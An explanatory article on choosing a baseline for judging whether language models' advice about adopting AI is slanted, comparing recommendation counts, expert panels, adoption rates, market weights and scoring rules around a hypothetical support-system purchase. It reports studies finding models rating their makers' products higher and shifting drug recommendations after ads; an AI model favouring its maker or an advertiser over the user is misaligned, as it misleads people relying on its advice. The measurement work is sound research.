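# Choosing a neutral baseline for judging whether advice about adopting AI is slanted

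## What does it mean for advice about adopting AI to be slanted?

Advice about adopting artificial intelligence (AI) is slanted when it favors one kind of option more than the evidence and the user's own interests justify. People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which software to buy, what to study, where to invest and which parts of a business to automate. The models often recommend AI. Some AI purchases do pay off, so this may be good advice or overselling, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Judging it requires a baseline, a standard of unslanted advice to compare it with. People disagree about how much enthusiasm for AI the facts warrant, so they also disagree about the baseline.

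In a hypothetical case, a company with 60 employees asks a language model whether to spend $200,000 on an AI customer-support system. The model recommends buying it and estimates a 75% chance that the system will pay for itself within two years.

### Slant, error, enthusiasm and prominence

If the company buys and never recovers its money, that is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, since a 75% forecast allows for failure one time in four. Suppose instead we knew that the true chance was 60%. The model's estimate would then have a signed error of +15 points (the estimate minus the true value). A single error of that size could still be noise. If the errors averaged +15 points over hundreds of AI projects and zero over comparable projects without AI, the model would be slanted toward AI. If they averaged +15 points for both, the model would be too optimistic about projects in general,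 not slanted toward AI.

Enthusiasm can be warranted. If three quarters of companies like this one do get their money back, the glowing answer is neutral, and an adviser who cautiously says 50% is slanted. Enthusiasm is slanted only when it exceeds what the facts support, and Dubash and Friedler (2026) measured such an excess directly in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products, then compared the rankings with the products' scores on performance benchmarks. The models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores would justify. By this measure, a model that ranks its maker's product first is not slanted if that product leads the benchmark. The comparison is possible because AI models have benchmark scores, whereas nobody publishes a score for how much a support system is worth to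 one particular 60-person company.

Without a baseline to subtract, a researcher can measure only AI prominence, which is how often and how high AI appears in a model's recommendations. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models usually rank AI first when they list it at all. They treat this as prominence rather than bias because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear.

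Advice can also be slanted against adoption. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study of 11 models, mostly on climate-related choices. Asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models agreed 70% of the time when the plan was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new. Some preference for existing plans may be justified, since stopping them has costs, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap that way. A company considering its first AI system is asking about a new plan, so a bias toward AI and a bias toward the status quo could affect the same answer and partly cancel out.

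The definition should include the user's own interests because advice can change for reasons unrelated to the user. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, though the patients' conditions were the same. A human trustee has a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the client's best interest. Chatbots have no such duty today, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes designing them as if they had one. A chatbot could put an advertiser ahead of a user without the user's knowledge.

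*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark of honesty in language models, uses a 1982 model of such conflicts by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. An adviser observes the true state, a number ω between 0 and 1, and can send the user any message without penalty. The user cannot verify the message and wants to take an action close to ω, while the adviser wants an action close to ω + b, where b is the size of the conflict between them. If the company ought to hand 30% of its support work to AI, ω is 0.3, and an adviser with b = 0.2 wants half of the work automated. An adviser with no conflict (b = 0) who mistakenly believes that ω is 0.5 will also push for automating half.

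### Three reasons an adviser may favour AI

Economists faced this problem decades ago when studying discrimination, because they could see an employer's choices but not the reasons for them. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls dropping the usual assumption that employers consider only productivity. He gave them "discrimination coefficients", which make race, gender and other personal characteristics part of their tastes. Such a taste is separate from any estimate of how well somebody does the job.

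Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 offered an explanation of discrimination that does not require hostility. In what economists call statistical discrimination, an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity relies on beliefs about the applicant's group. Becker notes that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because people whom employers expect to be less productive invest less in training and so become less productive. A similar loop is conceivable for AI. If every adviser expects AI to be profitable, companies buy it, staff learn to use it, suppliers improve it, and it becomes more profitable than it would have been otherwise.

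Economists usually model statistical discrimination as based on correct beliefs. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Of the 105 empirical papers on discrimination it reviews from ten leading journals, 61.9% discussed whether the discrimination came from taste or belief, but only 6.7% tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

Applied to AI, their distinction gives an adviser three possible reasons to recommend adopting it: an accurate belief that adoption is worthwhile, an inaccurate belief that it is, and a taste for AI regardless of the evidence. For a language model, "belief" can mean just the estimate its answers imply, and "taste" just a lean in its recommendations that persists when that estimate stays fixed. A taste produces slant, while an accurate belief does not. An inaccurate belief produces slant only when the evidence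 available at the time would have corrected it, so an adviser who reads good evidence properly and turns out to be wrong has only been unlucky.

Inaccurate beliefs could come from hype. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that public discussion and training text link AI to growth and innovation so often that models learn the association. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) makes this more plausible. Across six models, such training shifted results by roughly 14 to 23 points on test items at levels that the training had not covered. The web contains many delighted reactions to AI tools. A lean could also come from post-training, the later training that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, studied seven pairs of models and traced their geopolitical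 bias to this stage.

Some evidence also suggests that models have something like tastes. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models had consistent preferences among entities and that their donation advice followed those preferences without any instruction to act on them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested something closer to a purchasing decision. They posed as a software executive and asked GPT-4o to rate GPT-powered and Gemini-powered versions of a security product on a seven-point scale. When the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-powered version 5.74 and the Gemini-powered version 5.62. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88. The products had not changed, so accurate beliefs about them cannot explain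 the reversal. These are older models, though, and a preference for one brand of AI over another may not extend to a preference for AI over a human support team.

### Why one recommendation fits all three

Bohren and colleagues prove the point with a model of hiring that transfers easily to purchases. An evaluator sees a noisy signal *s* of a worker's productivity and holds a belief *m* about the average for the worker's group. She blends the two by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The weight on the group average is τ, which measures how tightly she thinks productivity clusters around it, and the weight on the signal is η, which measures how precise she thinks the signal is. She hires if the blended estimate reaches a threshold *u*, that is, if

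s ≥ ((τ + η)/η) · u − (τ/η) · m

An adviser's beliefs affect *m* and the weights, while the adviser's tastes affect *u*. For the invented case, let *s* be the net gain over two years estimated from the company's own figures, and *m* the average net gain the adviser expects from AI support systems. With equal weights, the rule simplifies to s ≥ 2u − m. A neutral adviser recommends anything with an expected gain of zero or more, so *u* is zero. An adviser with a taste for AI sets *u* lower for AI than for other purchases. The figures below are made up.

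| Reason for favouring AI | True average gain | Believed average gain (m) | Threshold (u) | Recommends AI if the company's figures show at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief | +$40,000 | +$40,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Inaccurate belief | −$20,000 | +$40,000 | $0 | −$40,000 |
| Taste | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$30,000 | −$40,000 |

When a company's own figures point to a $30,000 loss, all three advisers recommend the system. The accurate and the misinformed adviser both expect a gain of $5,000, while the one with a taste for AI expects a loss of $25,000 and recommends it anyway. When the figures point to a $50,000 loss, all three advise against it. Because they would give the same advice to every possible company, we can't tell them apart by their recommendations, however many we collect. Bohren and colleagues call a set of beliefs and preferences that all produce the same behaviour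 an isodiscrimination curve.

Data on how purchases turn out can sometimes rule out accurate belief as the explanation for the adviser's −$40,000 cut-off, but they can't rule out inaccurate belief or taste. If the true average gain is −$20,000, accurate belief can't explain the cut-off. If it is +$40,000, accurate belief could explain it, but so could a belief that the average was zero, combined with a threshold of −$20,000.

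Two further kinds of data can separate the sources, and Bohren and colleagues collected both. In their experiment, people playing employers saw 20 profiles and named the most they would pay to hire each worker, knowing that their earnings depended on how many questions the worker had answered correctly. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, if anything. In a standard analysis, this gap would have looked like a taste against Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what scores they expected, they found that most of the gap came from a mistaken belief that Americans had done much worse. After the researchers disclosed the true average scores, the employers' next offers moved in the direction those averages implied.

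It is easy to ask a language model what it believes, and the 75% in the invented case is an answer to that question. But the same system produces both the number and the recommendation, so whatever inflates one may inflate the other. The distinction between a mistaken belief and a taste also matters for the remedy, because better information should correct the belief but leave the taste unchanged.

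### Who gains, and by when

The claim that a purchase "pays off" is incomplete until we specify for whom and over what period. Suppose the support system saves nothing for six months, while the staff learn to use it, and $12,000 a month after that. After one year the company has recovered only $72,000 of its $200,000, so the purchase looks like a mistake. After two years it has recovered $216,000, which is more than it spent.

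Economists call such a dip before a rise a J-curve. Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser interviewed in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, says some companies are in the dip now because they have hired people to explore AI but have not yet learned to use it. The wait is longer for whole economies. In 高 (2026), *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom says that major technologies usually take more than ten years to have a material effect, and that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet barely affected the economy in their first five.

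The owner matters just as much. If the $12,000 a month is wages that the company no longer pays, its support staff lose what it gains. For society, those wages are a transfer, and the gain is what the former staff produce elsewhere, minus the cost of the system. Customers may get faster answers or worse ones. The manager who asked the question also has interests apart from the company's, such as a reputation for being modern. An adviser could be right about the company's money and wrong about everyone else's, or the reverse.

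In the invented case, the owner is the company and the horizon is two years, because those are the terms of the model's own forecast. The system pays for itself if the savings and extra profit it brings within 24 months cover the $200,000 and its running costs. A critic who thinks the company should also count its workers' losses has a serious point about what the company should want, but a model can answer the company's question without slant and without settling that point.

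### Why informed people disagree

Experts who agree on the method still disagree about AI's value. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. In May 2024, he concluded that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years, as 梁 (2026) recounts in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year but reached a very different forecast because they used different inputs, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains.

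Sceptics can point to recent American productivity figures, in which Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, whom 冯 also interviewed, finds no "AI miracle". Optimists reply that the figures lag behind the technology. Furman expects annual growth in labour productivity to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and argues that companies use only a small part of what existing models can do. Acemoglu's inputs date from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since, which favours the optimists on the share of tasks. It is harder to judge how fast companies turn the models' abilities into savings. None of these forecasts would settle whether a particular company should buy a particular system.

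### The candidate baselines

Critics could hold the model's answer, buy with a 75% chance of success, against any of these standards:

- A frequency count records how often models recommend AI when companies ask questions like this one, and compares the count with some rate that the critic considers proper.
- An expert panel gives the company's question to knowledgeable people and treats their typical answer as the neutral one.
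- Official records of things like wages and degrees show whether the model's estimates run higher for AI than for similar cases without it.
- Realized payoffs show, after two years, whether this company and others with the same advice recovered their money.
- A base rate, the share of past technology projects that succeeded or failed, gives a starting figure for the company's chances before anyone looks at its particulars.
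- A swap prompt repeats the company's question with another technology in place of AI, or with only the label changed, to see whether the 75% moves.
- Tests of consistency supply the model with evidence to see whether its advice follows, or ask for the chance of failure as well as the chance of success to see whether the two sum to 100%.

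## Does counting how often AI is recommended show slant?

A count measures how prominent AI is in a model's advice. It shows slant only when compared with how often AI should appear, and the obvious choices for that baseline all have problems.

### What the count found

In the revised 2026 version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt asked for five items in order, and none mentioned AI. The prompts covered investments, study, careers and startups, with five questions in each domain and five phrasings of each question. For example, "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" was also phrased as "List five most promising skills to learn at present."

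AI appeared in 827 of the 1,100 lists (75.18%), with an average position of 1.23 when it did. The results for individual models imply that it came first in at least 639 lists, or 58% of the total.

| Domain | Lists that include AI | 95% confidence interval | Average position when included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99.27% | 97.09% to 100% | 1.02 |
| Study | 98.55% | 94.91% to 100% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61.45% | 45.82% to 76.36% | 1.74 |
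| Investments | 41.45% | 28.73% to 54.91% | 1.32 |
| All | 75.18% | 69.00% to 81.09% | 1.23 |

Some of the gap between domains probably comes from the questions. Two of the five investment questions ask for asset classes and portfolio strategies, and AI is neither. If AI never appeared in answers to those two, its share on the other three (sectors, themes and long-term investments) would be 69%. AI fits the startup questions much more easily, because three of them ask for ideas for software, products or subscription software, and a founder can describe almost any of those as AI-powered.

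IBM's Granite-4.1-30B included AI in 57 of its 100 lists, and Google's Gemma-4-31B included it in 86. Yet Granite gave AI the better average position and put it first in at least 55 of those 57 lists. A model that mentions AI only where it is the obvious answer will tend to rank it very high, so a high average position alone doesn't show that a model favors AI.

### What counts as AI

Trabelsi and colleagues counted an entry as AI if it matched a dictionary they had fixed in advance. The dictionary covers explicit references to artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning, generative AI, large language models, neural networks and prompt engineering, as well as the word "AI" alone or at the start of a compound. A list counted if it had at least one matching entry.

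Anyone can apply this rule the same way, but it classifies some entries oddly. It leaves out "semiconductors", though buying shares in a chipmaker can be a bet on AI, and counts "AI-powered bookkeeping for dentists", though most of that business would be bookkeeping. Adding chips, data centres and robotics to the dictionary would probably raise the investment figure. Counting only entries whose main subject is AI would probably lower the startup figure, perhaps by a lot.

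The same problem would arise with the invented company. Suppose the model had recommended an ordinary ticketing system that uses a language model to summarize long emails. This would count as a recommendation to adopt AI under a loose rule, but as a recommendation to buy ticketing software under a strict one. As suppliers add AI features to existing products, a count under the loose rule will rise even if the models' advice stays the same.

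### "Best" and "right now"

All five phrasings in the experiment pair a superlative with a reference to the present: "top" with "right now", "best" with "currently", "leading" with "at the moment", "strongest" with "these days", and "most promising" with "at present". Trabelsi and colleagues cite a concurrent paper in their limitations, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which found that superlatives and words like "now" raise AI's share.

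Their check on phrasing could not have detected the effect of a superlative or a time word, because all five phrasings contained at least one of these. When they left out one phrasing at a time, AI's share of the remaining lists stayed between 72.05% and 76.70%. Those figures imply that AI's share was about 69% under one phrasing and about 88% under another, so wording matters even among these five.

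A plausible reason for the effect is that the questions differ in kind. "Which are the five leading startup sectors at the moment?" is close to a factual question about where founders and investors are going, so somebody who thought AI was a bubble could still answer "AI". The right answer to "What should I study?" depends on the student asking.

Models answer differently when asked to name something than when asked to recommend it, at least for brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested 102 models on 42 product categories and found that the brand they named differed from the brand they recommended in 26 categories. For running shoes, models named Nike but recommended Brooks. Trabelsi and colleagues' prompts begin with words like "Name" and "List", which fall somewhere between asking for a name and asking for a recommendation. Their 75% is therefore AI's share of answers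 to questions about what is in the lead, and it may not apply when a user describes a problem and asks for help.

The company would probably get more AI recommendations by asking "What is the best customer-support solution right now?" than by asking "How can we answer customers faster?" A researcher could therefore get a high or low count by choosing which question to use.

### Why the authors dropped the word "bias"

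Trabelsi and colleagues tested 17 models and found that every one placed AI, on average, significantly higher than third, the middle of a five-item list. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they called this pattern bias. In the revision they call it prominence, because no defensible reference gives a correct rate for AI. They still use the term overestimation for their experiments on salaries and courses, where official records supply true values.

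The change was right, because an average position of 3 is what we would expect from a model that placed AI at random in its lists, and nobody wants an adviser to do that. If a model always put index funds first among long-term investments, the same test would find a bias toward index funds, and a bias against whatever always came fifth. The test can show that a model consistently ranks some options above others, but that ranking may be correct.

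The January text also argued that proprietary models, which companies offer only through their own services, have a rigid default because they recommended AI almost every time in several domains. That consistency is weak evidence of a rigid default, since a good adviser who hears the same general question 100 times should give the same answer each time. The January experiment also used greedy decoding, a setting in which the model always produces its most likely next word, so a slight preference for AI could turn into a constant one.

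Even a perfect adviser's lists would not show how strong the case for AI is, because a top-five list records the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose AI is the best field for 10% of students, and every other field is best for fewer. A perfect adviser who knew nothing about the student would put AI first every time, which gives an inclusion rate of 100% and an average position of 1. If AI were the best field for 40% of students, the figures would be the same. The models' figures for study, 98.55% and 1.07, are close to these.

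Prominence is still worth measuring. When millions of students get the same first suggestion, the field may fill up and its wages fall, even if the suggestion would have been good for any one of them. Repeating the counts also shows how they change over time. Grok 4.1 Fast included AI in about 97% of its lists in January, the most of the four proprietary models, while Grok 4.3 included it in 65% in the revision, the least of the four. Proprietary models included AI more often than open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the gap fell from 13 percentage points in January to about 4 in the revision. These changes may come from the new models or from a difference in how the lists were coded.

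### Equal shares

Testing against the middle position treats every place in the list as equally likely. A related baseline treats every option as equally deserving. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products to choose. They measured how unevenly the recommendations fell with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

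GI = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n · Σxᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of distinct products that came up, and *xᵢ* is how often the *i*-th product came up, with products ordered from rarest to most common. The index is 0 when all products come up equally often and approaches 1 when a single product accounts for nearly all appearances. It averaged 0.92 across models and types of product. The authors interpret this as significant bias, with Apple and Microsoft consistently favoured.

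But Apple and Microsoft were also among the most valuable companies in the world, so a fund that held the whole market would score badly too. The index can also rise when advice becomes more varied. If a model recommends two stocks 50 times each, the index is 0. If it then mentions eight other stocks once each, the index rises to 0.73.

An equal-share baseline for AI depends on how the options are divided. In a separate part of the January paper, Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI with 13 other academic fields, such as physics, economics and civil engineering. If a model drew five of those 14 fields at random, AI would appear in 36% of its lists. If "artificial intelligence" were replaced with three entries that the dictionary also counts, such as machine learning, generative AI and prompt engineering, at least one of them would appear in 71% of random lists, even though the value of studying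 AI had not changed.

### What people already do

A critic could expect models to recommend AI about as often as similar companies use it, based on business surveys from statistics offices such as Eurostat and the US Census Bureau. This standard looks more realistic, but it assumes that companies have, on the whole, already made the right choice.

The critic must also decide which practice to measure. A survey that counts a company because one employee drafts emails with a chatbot will give a much higher figure than one that counts only automated customer support. The critic must also choose between the share of companies that already use AI and the share of current buyers who choose it. Imagine 100 companies much like the invented one, of which 20 already run an AI support system at the start of the year. Ten of the others buy a new support system this year, and six of those ten choose AI.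 The share of users is then 20%, and the share of buyers choosing AI is 60%. A model that recommended AI to 40% of the companies that asked would seem to recommend it too often compared with the first figure and too rarely compared with the second.

The University of Waterloo study of 11 models compared how often they recommended electric cars with how often people buy them. The models recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where sales are very high, than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people buy them. Judged by sales, the models are slanted against electric cars. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, would set the baseline higher than current sales because he thinks the climate requires faster change than they reflect. A critic who believed that subsidies had pushed sales above what suits drivers would set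 it lower. Sales depend on prices, subsidies, charging points and habit, so neither of them can prove their case with sales figures.

The same study's policy questions show a worse problem, which is that a chatbot's advice can depend on whether a plan is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes how the questions were designed. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, each with a trade-off that they varied from 1% to 100%, and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. In one pair, a political staffer is considering a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate and lose 1% of the turbines' emissions savings. The chatbot advises against it. When the rule already exists and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it. The 70% and 34% approval rates for existing and new plans come from 28,800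 such responses by six of the 11 models. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

Readers can interpret that result without knowing the correct approval rate, because it compares the models' answers with each other. It indicates a lean toward whatever is already in place. Adoption figures are a poor way to detect this lean because a model that only repeats common practice will match them closely. Such a model will seldom recommend AI support while few companies have it and will often recommend it once most do, and a critic who uses adoption as the baseline will call the model neutral both times.

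The lean may not extend to business software. In the study, 40% of recipe suggestions were vegetarian or vegan and 21% of home heating suggestions were heat pumps. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in either. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. Some of this may be sound advice, since a driver who already has a charger at home has a good reason to buy another electric car.

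Adoption figures may also come to depend more on the models. The Waterloo researchers plan to watch whether people start buying things through AI platforms. If companies buy what models recommend, the recommendations will affect the adoption rate, and agreement between the two will be weaker evidence that the advice is neutral.

### Market weights

Investment advice has a better-founded candidate for a neutral baseline. An investor with no special knowledge can hold every asset in proportion to its total market value, as many index funds do. If AI companies make up 20% of the market, she puts 20% of her money into them. Prices already combine the judgments of optimists and sceptics who have money at stake, so an adviser who recommends more than 20% must think those investors have missed something.

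Somebody still has to decide which companies count as AI companies. Microsoft, for example, could reasonably be included or excluded. In a hypothetical market, firms that sell mainly AI might make up 5% of the total, or 15% with chipmakers included, or 35% with the large technology companies added.

Market weights are also shares of money, whereas Trabelsi and colleagues counted mentions. A model that includes AI in 41% of its investment lists might advise putting 5% or 50% of a portfolio into AI. Zhi and colleagues asked for amounts in many of their prompts, and a researcher could compare such amounts directly with market weights.

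The harder objection to market weights is that a bubble would distort them. In January, Trabelsi and colleagues contrasted the models' enthusiasm for AI investments with the caution of the International Monetary Fund and with warnings that AI is a bubble. Market weights can't support that criticism, because if investors have overpriced AI shares, AI's weight in the market is too high as well, and an adviser who follows it will recommend more AI as the bubble grows.

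Outside investments, the nearest equivalent baseline is a product's share of sales, which is more clearly unsuitable. In Parikh's study, the brands that models name are market leaders, but the ones they recommend are mostly niche and specialist. Measured against sales, the recommendations would look slanted in many categories, even though a specialist may well make the better running shoe. Parikh bases the suspicion of a brand preference on training instead. In three open training pipelines, the recommended brand shifted by 11 to 24 points during preference optimization, a stage of post-training that teaches a model which answers are better, but the data for that stage contained almost no brands. Counting a finished model's recommendations can't replace this evidence, which comes from observing changes during training.

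### The company's question under each baseline

A researcher could ask the model the invented company's question for 100 similar companies with different workloads and budgets. Suppose the model recommends the AI system to 50 of them. The reference shares here are invented.

| Baseline | Reference share | Verdict on 50 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of two options: buy or don't buy | 50% | Neutral |
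| Equal shares of five options: AI system, more staff, outside call centre, better help pages, no change | 20% | Slanted toward AI |
| Companies that already use AI support | 20% | Slanted toward AI |
| This year's buyers of support systems who chose AI | 60% | Slanted against AI |
| AI's share of spending on support software | 35% | Slanted toward AI |

None of these shares takes account of the companies' workloads or budgets. They also aren't chances of success, so a critic can't judge the model's 75% forecast against them. Even a model that recommended the system at the correct rate could be giving bad advice. If the system would pay for itself at exactly 50 of the 100 companies, a model that recommended it only to the other 50 would match the correct rate but be wrong about all 100.

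## Can a panel of people set the right level of enthusiasm?

A panel can show how much enthusiasm well-informed people think AI deserves, which may be the best estimate available before any results come in. But experts' views can be slanted too. In one careful test, experts predicted that AI would cut programmers' working time by more than a third, but the programmers worked more slowly with it.

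### Why ask experts?

A panel can consider differences between companies that a count of recommendations leaves out. Panel members can read the invented company's ticket volumes, wages and supplier contract, then estimate the chance that the purchase will pay for itself. They may also know things that no dataset records, such as how often suppliers deliver late. For a new technology, there may be little evidence besides the panel's judgment, because companies that buy a system this year won't know for two years whether they got their money back.

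How far to trust experts depends on the task. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the research. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Long-range political prediction offers neither, and in 2005 Philip Tetlock found that expert judgment tends to be unreliable there. Paul Meehl had shown in 1954 that simple mechanical rules often beat the unstructured judgment of clinicians. Tetlock later found that people who used structured methods and checked their forecasts regularly did much better. Researchers call the best of them superforecasters.

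AI purchases are a hard case by these standards. A head of customer support may choose an AI system only once every few years, and the products change between purchases. A consultant sees more purchases but may never learn which ones paid off.

### How to build a panel

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) completed the survey, even though it paid $100 an hour. It took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups by experience and continent, which changed the results little. But if economists who find AI exciting are more willing to spend eight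 hours on the survey, the participants within each group will be too enthusiastic, and this weighting won't correct for that.

The questions must be precise enough for someone to check the answers later. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 with concrete examples. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents and paralegals. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are. The researchers also supplied historical data and asked participants to reconsider contradictory answers.

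For the invented company, a panel could estimate the chance that the AI support system will pay for itself within two years, as the model did. "Is AI support a good idea?" is too vague. The panel should be given the same information as the model. If the panel is given the company's accounts and the model is given only a one-sentence question, some of the gap between their answers will come from the accounts.

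The organizers must then combine the answers, and their method can change the verdict. Karger and colleagues asked each person for a low, a middle and a high forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). For US growth up to 2030 under rapid AI progress, the median of the economists' low forecasts was 1.2% a year, and the median of their high forecasts was 5.5%. The researchers also fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which keeps more of the disagreement and gave a range of 1.21% to 6.42%. An adviser who predicted 6% growth would be outside the first range but inside the second.

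Goldfarb and colleagues use experts to label AI answers, so they need a single label for each answer. When reasonable experts still disagree, they ask a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. A near tie then produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so this is a poor way to set a baseline for a disputed forecast.

When the outcomes are in, we can score the forecasts. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

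Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose the panel's median for the invented company is 55%, against the model's 75%.

| Forecast | Score if the system pays off | Score if it doesn't | Average if it pays off at 70 of 100 similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.2125 |
| Panel: 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2325 |

If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by giving their honest belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". In the long run, the model will score better than the panel if the true chance is above 65%, and worse if it is below. With a true chance of 70%, though, it would take about 340 companies for the expected difference between their scores to reach twice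 its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation.

### What panels expect from AI

Karger and colleagues' panels gave these median forecasts for annual US economic growth, averaged over the five years before each date. The recent rate was 2.4%.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2030, if AI progress is rapid | By 2050 | By 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
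| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups expected almost the same growth by 2030, close to the country's current rate. The average economist gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance, but the economists expected companies to take a long time to put AI to use, and an aging population and trade wars to offset some of the gains. Their median forecast was still higher than eight of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions.

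The medians are close, but people within each group disagreed more than the groups did. When the researchers combined the economists' probability curves, the range for growth by 2030 ran from 0.73% to 4.56%. The disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI would arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse. If Karger and colleagues are right, better evidence about what the models can do will not settle most of the dispute over their economic value.

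Other panels show a similar mixture. Karger and colleagues report that in polls by the Clark Center, which regularly questions leading American economists, most respondents agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. A single survey also goes out of date, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a way to turn bold claims about AI into forecasts that can be proved false.

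A panel's recommendations are less useful as a baseline than its estimates. The public and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had similar expectations about growth but wanted different policies. The economists favored retraining workers (71.8% support) and mostly rejected a job guarantee (13.7%), while the public supported both kinds of measure. Two panels could likewise agree that the company has a 55% chance of getting its money back but disagree about whether it should buy. That disagreement would reflect their attitudes to risk or job losses, so it can't show whether the model's 75% is too high.

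### A speed-up that experts expected and nobody found

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, compared expert forecasts with a measured result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects, most of them short, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

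Earlier studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both without saving time. In this study, the programmers defined each task before the coin toss, and the researchers compared the hours spent. The researchers also described the experiment in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning and asked them to predict the result.

| Who | Estimated change in time with AI | Signed error |
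|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% | −58 points |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | −57 points |
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | −43 points |
| Programmers, after the study | −20% | −39 points |
| Measured over 246 tasks | +19% | |

The negative errors mean that everyone expected AI to save more time than it did. Even the programmers, who had just spent many hours using it, thought it had made them faster when it had actually slowed them down. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at estimating in general.

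If an adviser had told these programmers that AI would make no difference to their speed, the advice would have looked slanted against AI by 39 points compared with the economists' forecast, but it would actually have been 19 points too favorable.

The experts had a small financial incentive to be careful. Most could earn up to $50, and about a third could earn $100. The first group was paid the larger of zero and $50 × (1 − error²), with the error measured on a ratio of completion times. An error of 0.1 cost 50 cents, and an error of 0.5 cost $12.50. The researchers acknowledge that the floor at zero makes the rule improper, since someone who is certain to get nothing loses nothing by being further off. This only matters for errors above 1, so it is unlikely to explain why both groups of experts were so optimistic.

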